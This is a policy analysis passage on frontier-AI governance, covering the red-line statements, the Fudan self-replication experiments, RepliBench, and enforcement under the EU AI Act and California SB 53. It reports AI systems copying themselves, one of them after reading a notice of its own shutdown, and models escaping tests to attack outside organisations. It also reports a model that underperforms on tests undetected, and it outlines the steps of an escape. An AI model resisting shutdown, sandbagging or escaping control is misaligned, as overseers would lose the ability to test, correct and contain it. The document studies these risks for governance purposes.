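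The developers' own promise is much weaker. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording lets a company that already invites outside testers continue to do so, but a company that invites none can argue that this is its existing practice. Although the promise came after the Gemini dispute, it doesn't specify when testing must happen or when a company must name its testers.

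The developers also promised mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. These mechanisms would help a company carry out a decision to halt, but the Paris Call does not specify conditions that would require a company to use them, or let anyone else order it to.

The signatories committed in general terms to sharing information about incidents and to early warning systems, but they were more tentative about the details. They "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI, and other warning signs. They will also explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

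OpenAI and Hugging Face, the developer and the victim in the July 2026 attack, both signed the Paris Call. If a government had quickly received an alert from each company about such an attack, it could have asked whether the model had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold while OpenAI was still deciding. But the call does not require a company to reconsider its determination after an alert or to answer a government's questions.

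The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make it easier for outsiders to compare models. They did not agree on how much risk is too much. The text does not mention thresholds, set deadlines or include a procedure for complaints. It credits the Seoul commitments with laying some of the groundwork but does not repeat their promise to halt. Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked enforcement power.

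The Canadian version of the Paris call asks for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The version from Macron's office, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification" to that list. Neither version names anyone to verify that a company has kept its promises.

### What voluntary commitments can do

Supporters of the Seoul commitments did not expect them to be enough on their own. Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, predicted in 2024 that they would speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but wrote that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

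These predictions have held up fairly well. By March 2025 METR (2025) was analysing nine additional safety policies, and it noted that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents in response to Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the summit, but the public deadline probably pushed some other companies to write one sooner.

The frameworks also gave companies and governments a common vocabulary of thresholds, severe risks and mitigations. Legislators could then require developers to publish and follow a kind of document that many developers already had. California's AI safety law, SB 53, builds on this practice. The law would have been harder to write in 2023, when hardly any company had a framework.

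Miller's objection is still serious. The Gemini complaint led Google to name its testers, but only after five months and the attention of two magazines. It also concerned things outsiders could see, such as a missing document and an unanswered question. If the parliamentarians had suspected that Google wrongly concluded the model had not crossed a threshold, they would have needed the test results and an explanation of how Google interpreted them. The Seoul commitments let a company withhold such details from the public if they are sensitive enough, and share them with its home government only "as appropriate".

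## Red-line statements and the claim that AI can already copy itself

The dangers that ministers named in Seoul included a model that could copy itself without permission. Two months earlier, a group of scientists meeting in Beijing had gone further and declared that no AI system should be able to do this. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems could already do so.

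The scientists called their limit a red line, meaning something an AI must never do or be able to do, whatever the safeguards. A company whose model crosses a threshold can usually carry on once it has added enough protection, but a red line doesn't allow this. It therefore matters a great deal who decides that a system has crossed one.

### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of leading AI scientists from China and elsewhere. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that 24 technical and governance experts signed the statement from the second meeting, held on March 10 and 11, 2024. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. A former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs and some British government officials also signed.

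IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines. The first forbids AI that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". No system should act to "unduly" increase its own power, or "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The fifth rules out any system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four. The others depend on this one, because test results are unreliable if a model can fake them.

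The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. They suggested rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This is a very demanding rule-out standard, but the signatories did not say who developers would have to convince.

The signatories came closest to saying who would decide when they proposed an international audit. They wanted each country to register its most powerful models and adopt rules that matched a global standard. A country whose rules failed the audit would lose access to global markets. Because the auditors would judge a country's rules rather than its models, national regulators would presumably decide whether a particular model had crossed a line, and in 2024 few countries had a regulator with the expertise. The signatories also called for multilateral institutions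 with enforcement powers but did not describe how these would work.

They wanted good tests for each red line to exist before there was a meaningful risk of crossing it. IDAIS returned to the problem in Venice in September 2024. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants proposed emergency agreements under which national AI safety authorities would meet and commit to registering models and disclosing information about them. The Fudan announcement came three months later.

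### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The next attempt was aimed at diplomats. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) announced a campaign on September 22, 2025, during the UN General Assembly, for governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including Bengio, Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer.

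The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for "clear and verifiable" red lines but does not endorse any in particular, though its organisers give examples. Some concern how people use AI, such as letting it control the launch of nuclear weapons. Others concern what AI can do, such as a ban on systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

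The organisers go further on enforcement than the Beijing signatories. They envisage a treaty that governments would write into national law, with regulators who license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could then examine the AI systems themselves, whatever company or country they came from, to verify that they comply. The organisers do not explain what would happen if this body disagreed with a national regulator, or whether its findings would bind anyone.

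The campaign's listed next steps were more modest than its headline goal. By the end of 2026, the organisers hoped for a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them, neither of which would be an agreement on red lines. They also hoped that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 would produce a set of clear, verifiable red lines.

The dialogue took place, and Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, according to IISD, which covers UN meetings. The next session is not until May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for independent verification and common safety limits (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). The same month, national leaders proposed an institution to convene states, set standards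 and "enable verification", according to the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland.

On November 23 the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados. According to the Finnish transport ministry, the main message was that AI should be "human-centric" and well governed (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). A day later, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported on a new timetable from Guterres that runs to late 2027. With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement the campaign wanted.

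The organisers have some evidence of progress. They held six workshops in five countries and say the same six areas of risk came up at each one, including loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. But people can agree that an area is dangerous long before they agree where to set its red line.

### Two systems that copied themselves

The Fudan team had already tried to apply one of these lines to real systems. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which they stressed were weaker than the leading commercial models. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. The researchers could not have used a closed model such as OpenAI's o1 in the same way, because any "copy" would still have depended on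 OpenAI's servers.

The researchers counted an attempt as successful if a running AI system created a second one that had the same functions, stayed running and did not depend on the first. Each model worked inside a software wrapper that let it plan, give commands to a computer and read the results. The model's weights and the wrapper's code were already in its working folder. The researchers told the system to replicate itself on the same device and then did not intervene, apart from automated reminders never to give up.

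Llama succeeded in five of ten attempts and Qwen in nine of ten, and neither ever refused. The systems solved some problems ingeniously. When the usual tools for checking a network connection were missing, one system wrote its own. They also made some odd mistakes, such as shutting down the process running the system's own model in one failed attempt. In earlier trials, a system had also copied itself to another machine over a local network.

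Pan and colleagues declared that these systems had "already surpassed the self-replicating red line". They warned that AI systems might take over more devices, "form an AI species" and collude against people. They called for international action.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but five successes are enough to show that a system can copy itself, and these systems worked out the steps themselves. The warning about an AI species goes far beyond this evidence, because people had supplied the computer, the weights and the wrapper. The researchers left it to future work to test whether a system could acquire such resources itself.

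In their follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested a larger sample of 32 models on a harder task. Each system had to log in to a separate virtual machine with credentials the researchers provided, move its files there, install missing software and start a working copy. Eleven of the 32 managed this at least once in ten attempts, although the paper's discussion section puts the number at nine. The best success rate was 70%. More capable models generally did better, but one that succeeded had only about 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer.

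The other 21 systems may also be capable, since a system that succeeds one time in ten has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

The follow-up also addressed the objection that the systems copied themselves only because someone told them to. The researchers gave one system a notice that it would be replaced by a new version and permanently shut down. They asked it to analyse the notice and try to keep the system running during the upgrade, and it copied itself to another machine. They say it did this "without explicit instructions", which is literally true, but a request to keep the system running is a strong hint. They also report only one success and don't say how often the system did something else.

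### RepliBench and the rest of an escape

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the same danger, and reached almost the opposite conclusion. It found that the leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly.

The institute asked whether a model could escape from its developer and keep itself running. It divided this into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, taking the model's weights from the developer, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping that copy running for a long time. It built 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five models on them. The models could rent cloud computers and extract weights from simple security set-ups. They struggled to pass the identity checks that many services require and to set up copies that would last.

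| | Fudan studies | RepliBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the tests covered | One complete act of copying | Separate parts of an escape |
| Computing power | Researchers provided it | Models had to obtain it |
| The model's weights | Already within the system's reach | Models had to extract them |
| How long a copy had to last | Long enough to respond to a message | Long periods, in some tasks |
| Conclusion | Systems have crossed the red line | No credible threat yet |

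The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine of those it also scored above 50% on the hardest versions of the tasks. These scores measure the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which is also how the Fudan follow-up decided that a system could replicate. This measure is generous, because a model can reach 50% while succeeding in only about 7% of single attempts.

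Suppose that a model has to complete one such task from each of the four parts to escape. It would complete all four about one time in 16 if it got ten tries at each, and about one time in 50,000 if it got only one try at each. The true odds depend on whether anyone notices the failures. A model can keep retrying a software installation, but a failed attempt to steal its own weights may alert the developer.

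The two sets of results hardly conflict. The Fudan team found that a system can copy itself fairly easily when it has everything it needs. The institute counted copying as one part of an escape, and found that models could not yet do some of the other parts reliably. An open-weight model copying itself, as in the Fudan tests, adds little danger on its own, since anyone can already download another copy.

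Pan and colleagues complained that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested models on component tasks, such as installing a different and smaller model, without publishing enough detail about their wrappers. The complaint is fair, because a system that fails one component may still find a way around it when it has the whole job to do, and a poor wrapper can make a capable model look incapable. But nobody can responsibly test a full escape, because that would mean letting a model steal its weights and release itself on the internet. For the most dangerous parts, controlled tests of components are the best evidence available.

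The Fudan team had less support for presenting its result as a correction of the companies' low risk ratings. The follow-up quotes OpenAI's framework of the time, in which one route to the top level of risk required a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild". Neither Fudan study tested whether a system could earn money or survive in the wild.

Later tests gave the Fudan team's claim more support. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60%, although the institute still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. Models have improved a lot since then. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke out of one system and into another. They weren't trying to copy themselves, but those steps are among the hardest parts of an escape, so the reassuring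 verdict of April 2025 is now too old to rely on.

### Nobody had to answer

The Fudan declaration led mostly to more research. No organisation had the job of deciding whether the researchers were right. The Beijing signatories had described institutions that they wanted but that did not exist, and the ministers in Seoul had not offered to rule on particular models. RepliBench was a research finding and did not settle the Fudan claim. Under the Beijing statement, Meta and Alibaba would have had to demonstrate that their models could not cross the line, but nobody had the authority to require this.

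The Global Call for AI Red Lines also treated the matter as unsettled. Its organisers list self-replication among the lines that governments might draw. They cite a forecast that AI could gain the ability to replicate and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. At least nine months after the Fudan team declared the line crossed, the organisers evidently thought the main danger was still ahead.

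Even a body with the authority to accept the declaration would have had few options. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to be able to stop the distribution and operation of dangerous models, but no regulator can take back every copy of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. For such models, the decision about whether a red line has been crossed and any enforcement therefore have to come before release.

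OpenAI's Astra can also underperform on tests undetected when told to, which is uncomfortably close to the fifth Beijing red line, on systems that can mislead their designers. Whether Astra crossed that line depends on whether it could do this "consistently" and whether it matters that the testers asked for it, and as with replication, no adjudicator exists to decide.

### What counts as copying itself

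The Fudan claim would also have been hard to rule on because the Beijing statement is ambiguous. Its signatories wrote that no system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This could mean that a system needs both, so one that can copy itself with approval but no assistance has crossed the line, or that only copying with neither is forbidden. In the main Fudan experiments, the researchers told the systems to copy themselves, which looks like approval. They gave no help during the attempts, but it is unclear whether providing the computer and the wrapper counts as assistance. The Global Call's example avoids some of this ambiguity by mentioning only authorisation.

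Both versions are about what a system can do, and a system that can copy itself when told to can presumably also do it without being told. On that reading, the Fudan team was right, and small models that people run at home have been over the line since 2024. But if so, the line is in the wrong place, because it includes systems that pose little danger and gives no extra warning about the ones that could escape.

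The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Pan and colleagues quote, would forbid any attempt at self-replication, successful or not, because it would indicate "unacceptable intent". This rule would be easier to apply, since an investigator could look at what a system did instead of estimating what it might do. It would probably clear the systems in the main Fudan experiments, which were following instructions. The system that copied itself after reading about its own shutdown would be harder to judge. But the rule would give no warning before the first attempt, which might succeed.

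Supporters of red lines have a good reply to complaints about vague wording. Scientists from rival countries, or 300 public figures, could never have agreed on a detailed test, and most of them would have been the wrong people to write one. The Global Call for AI Red Lines leaves definitions to later "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". A treaty could state the principle and let a technical body write the tests and update them as models change. The line doesn't have to be perfect either. British nuclear regulators treat a specific risk of death as unacceptable, and having that number is much better than having none, even though risks just above and below it barely differ.

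*Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), by The Future Society, one of the two organisations that manage the campaign, adds that evidence from real incidents could help to "identify, refine, and enforce" lines that begin as theory. This is sensible for most risks but works less well for a successful escape, because the first serious incident might be very hard to undo.

The campaign's organisers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that such agreements can work. Its verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile, but to find out what a model can do, they would have to get it to show the ability in tests, and the Fudan team and the UK institute reached nearly opposite conclusions within five months. An agreement on AI would depend far more on who writes the tests and who interprets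 them, and the broad wording leaves both questions for later.

Broad wording can also hide disagreements among signatories. The organisers write that companies have already begun to put red lines into practice, and quote OpenAI's rule on halting development at the Critical level. But OpenAI's framework allowed the company to release Astra, a Critical model, once it judged the safeguards sufficient. A red line that applied regardless of safeguards would have prohibited that release, and the campaign's signatories have never had to say which kind of red line they meant.

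## The EU AI Act: a regulator with a procedure

The European Union has the kind of public authority that red-line campaigners want, although it enforces much milder limits than they propose. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can class a model as posing "systemic risk" against the developer's wishes. It can also test the model, fine the developer and, in extreme cases, take the model off the European market. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work.

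These rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. A developer can still sell a model labelled as a systemic risk, provided it evaluates the model, assesses and reduces its risks, reports serious incidents and keeps the model secure.

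### How the Commission classifies a model

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out two ways a model can enter the category. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", measured with suitable tools such as benchmarks, and the Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria that include the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users.

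Above 10^25 operations, the presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to show that its model is an exception. Below that figure, if the developer hasn't notified the Commission, the Commission has to show that the model poses systemic risk.

If a developer decides on March 1, 2027 to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the procedure to follow is in *Article 52*, which is also in the European Commission's edition.

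1. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, points out that developers allocate computing power in advance. The clock therefore starts in March, even if training doesn't.
2. By the middle of March, the developer sends the notification with evidence that the model will meet the threshold. If it wants an exception, it sends its arguments at the same time.
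3. The Commission considers the arguments. It rejects them if they are not "sufficiently substantiated" and the developer has failed to demonstrate that the model poses no systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision.
4. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the category. The Commission also has to publish a list of such models, leaving out trade secrets.

The second step is awkward because the model has not been trained in March 2027. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can win an exception only by arguing from the model's capabilities. This developer would have to rely on forecasts or smaller trial models, which a cautious regulator could reasonably find unconvincing. The presumption probably applies in the meantime, so a slow decision hurts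 the developer more than the public.

Suppose the developer then trains a second model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and the model is nearly as good as the best on the market. The developer should notify the Commission of this model too if it has high-impact capabilities, but the developer has to judge whether it does. If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

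Suppose the Commission designates a model on September 1, 2027. The developer can request a reassessment from March 1, 2028, six months later, if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 provides this reassessment only for models the Commission has designated, so the developer of the first model, whose arguments failed at step 3, cannot use it.

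This procedure is much clearer than any company's. It specifies who decides, who has to prove what, and when the developer may try again. But it is between the Commission and the developer, and Article 52 doesn't let anyone else see or answer the developer's arguments for an exception.

### How outside evidence gets in

The main route for outside evidence is the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts described in the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Under *Article 90* in the Commission's edition, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category.

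An alert must give reasons. It must also contain at least:

- a point of contact at the developer
- a description of the relevant facts and why the panel is raising the alert
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered for itself.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, which is sensible for a warning, but the voting rule is stricter. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the panel's rules, requires a simple majority of all panel members to issue an alert, which is 31 votes if the panel is full. The drafters wanted this because an alert could have serious consequences for a developer. Two dozen experts could therefore be worried about a model and still be unable to send an alert.

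An alert does not oblige the Commission to investigate. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", so the legislators evidently expected a response. But the operative article doesn't require the Commission to respond or to tell the panel why it hasn't. The panel's role is advisory, though it has a formal way to raise concerns, which outside scientists don't have at any of the companies.

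The Commission's strongest power is to test a model itself. Under *Article 92* in the European Commission's edition, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the Board, to check the developer's compliance when the information the developer provided is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to run the tests.

These experts would get access that METR had to ask Anthropic for. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, and allows the European Commission to demand at least as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

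When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it has to consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably the right rule, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that make them. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

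The public might learn less from such an evaluation than it did from METR's redacted reports. The regulation has detailed rules protecting business secrets and doesn't require the Commission to publish what its experts find.

The third route, complaints, is narrow. A "downstream provider", meaning a company that builds an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model, can complain that the model's developer has broken the rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) tells complainants to identify themselves, give reasons and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the allegation. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them.

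The European Commission's public *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers. An academic who finds a dangerous capability therefore has no formal right to complain about it, and neither does a company attacked by someone else's model, unless it also builds on that model. People who work with a developer can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. The academic could still write to a member of the panel, but 30 of that member's colleagues would also have to agree.

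### Risk tiers under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice largely determines what happens once a model is in the systemic-risk category. The Code is a set of commitments from July 2025 that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

A company that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security sets its own risk tiers, which are thresholds defined mainly by what a model can do, like the ones in the company frameworks. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* lists the four kinds of risk the company has to cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and commits not to go ahead with a model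 if the risk isn't.

The Act's legal category is easy to confuse with developers' own risk tiers because both have thresholds. The law determines which developers must have tiers, but each developer decides where its tiers are and whether a model has reached them. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is in the legal category even if it falls below every serious tier its developer has set. Similarly, the Commission's decision that a model poses systemic risk doesn't settle whether the model has reached a developer's tier, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold.

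The Code is firmer about outside testing than the companies' own policies are. A signatory has to have qualified, independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. It has two exceptions:

- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process.
- The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

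This is the reverse of Anthropic's policy, which requires outside review only after the company has found that a model crossed a threshold. Under the Code, a company needs a reason to skip outside review. But the first exception brings back part of the problem, because it depends on the developer's own view of how safe the new model is.

The quality of the outside test is also uncertain. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice. The AI Office has been working on who should count as a qualified and independent evaluator, and has published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (European Commission). It has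 since sought advice on embedded evaluations, in which evaluators have continuing access inside the company (European Commission, *Call for participants*).

After the tests, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and who inside the company makes that decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four jobs that a signatory must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company must describe these assignments in its framework. Google DeepMind's public framework does not name its "appropriate governance function", which would be hard to reconcile with that requirement if the company gave the AI Office nothing else.

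The Code leaves the determination with the company, but the company's decision is no longer final. Under Article 89, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office can monitor whether developers follow the Code. If the Commission thinks a developer has misjudged a risk, it can evaluate the model and demand safeguards. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

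Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which can run to 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can also see the evidence in the Commission's file, subject to limits on confidential material. In an emergency, the Commission can act first and keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. Neither the fine nor the emergency measure requires a finding that the model has crossed a threshold, because the legal question is whether the developer met its obligations.

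### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. They include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, left the provisions on classification and evaluation unchanged. The European Commission's consolidated text of July 27 marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, none of which are in Articles 51, 52 or 92.

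On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. Before the requests, he had found the Office very cooperative.

The AI Office then turned to two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model under test had reached the internet and broken into three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office asked both companies for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests addressed "security, external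 evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

By late November the Commission had asked further questions. According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

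On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) framed the question as whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during tests, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

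Two models attacked Hugging Face, and the exemption fits the unreleased one better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the European market, OpenAI owed duties for it, and running it in a test shouldn't cancel them. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. If that is right, the law has a serious gap, since a company's most capable model is usually one it hasn't released yet.

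By December 6, no qualified alert, model evaluation under Article 92 or dispute over a systemic-risk classification had become public. The scientific panel may have sent an alert privately, because its rules provide a secure channel for alerts and don't require it to announce them. The panel is also new, and first met in person on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

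The Commission has so far investigated models' behavior and has not publicly tested anyone's claim about a model's capabilities. But four months is a short time, and regulators normally ask for documents before demanding a model's weights.

### Is a count of operations good enough?

Objections to the 10^25 figure come from both directions. Maldonado, who sees "no strong technical basis" for compute thresholds, argues that they will soon include too many models. When the United States adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had crossed it, and the first did so in February 2025. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, all of which would exceed the EU's threshold at least tenfold. Many of their developers would face audits and paperwork for models that pose no unusual danger.

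The same thresholds will also miss models that matter. Suppose better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about 4 × 10^23 (10^25 ÷ 27), far below the threshold. A developer can also distil a large model into a small one, which inherits much of the large model's behaviour with a fraction of the computing power. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, and a count of training operations leaves that out.

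Defenders of the threshold can reply that the EU uses it only to decide which providers must notify the Commission. No capability test could do that in March 2027, before the model in the example existed. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that in EU law a high compute count is sufficient for the category but not necessary, whereas the placeholder definition in President Biden's order depended on the count alone. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, exempt one above it, or change the threshold through secondary legislation. US state laws with similar thresholds provide no comparable right to an exception.

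This reply is mostly convincing, but it leaves the Commission with a lot of work. Article 52 allows a developer to argue that its model "exceptionally" does not pose a systemic risk. If 200 models are far above the threshold by 2030, most of them can't be among the most advanced, and requests for exceptions will be common. The Commission would then have to decide many of these requests or raise the threshold. Raising it would spare harmless models, but it would also exclude more of the capable models that were trained efficiently, and the Commission would have to identify those itself.

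The capability criterion also has a flaw. As Maldonado explains, the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but a model keeps its dangerous capabilities after newer ones overtake it. Maldonado counts the comparison as a strength because it keeps the category small. The Commission could keep an overtaken model in the category because of its impact, but it would have to make that case itself.

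### Can the AI Office check what it is told?

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR needed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study one threshold at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. At that rate, the unit could run about 14 such studies at once if it did nothing else, but it has to cover four kinds of risk at every major developer. A developer facing a fine may also be less helpful than Anthropic was.

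The AI Office can appoint outside experts, draw on the panel and require companies to hand over their own test results, so its own staff don't have to do everything. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. A developer seeking an exception has to supply the evidence, which further reduces the Office's work.

But the regulator can rely on supplied evidence only as far as it can check it. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and two other groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Their concern is justified even for the simplest number in the Act, because outsiders currently usually have to trust a developer's own count of operations.

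## The United States: state disclosure laws and federal intervention

The American states that regulate frontier AI have no equivalent of the EU's AI Office. California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish their own safety policies and report serious incidents. The federal government has no comparable statute, but in June 2026, without publishing a threshold or a test result, it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release.

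### California enforces the developer's own promises

SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

Each of these companies has to publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, assesses its models against them, and uses third parties. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer decides which capabilities would make that risk unacceptable, since the law doesn't specify them, and also decides whether a particular model has them.

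SB 53 requires a developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement by the time it releases a new model. A developer that uses no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so, much as under the Seoul commitments, which had no such deadline. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was large enough for the law to cover, a delay like Google's in publishing its model card would probably be illegal today. SB 53 exempts releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but that exemption would probably not strengthen Google's "experimental" defence.

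Only California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists a company's failure to follow its own framework among the violations, each of which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. For the smallest company covered, that maximum is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $15 million. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

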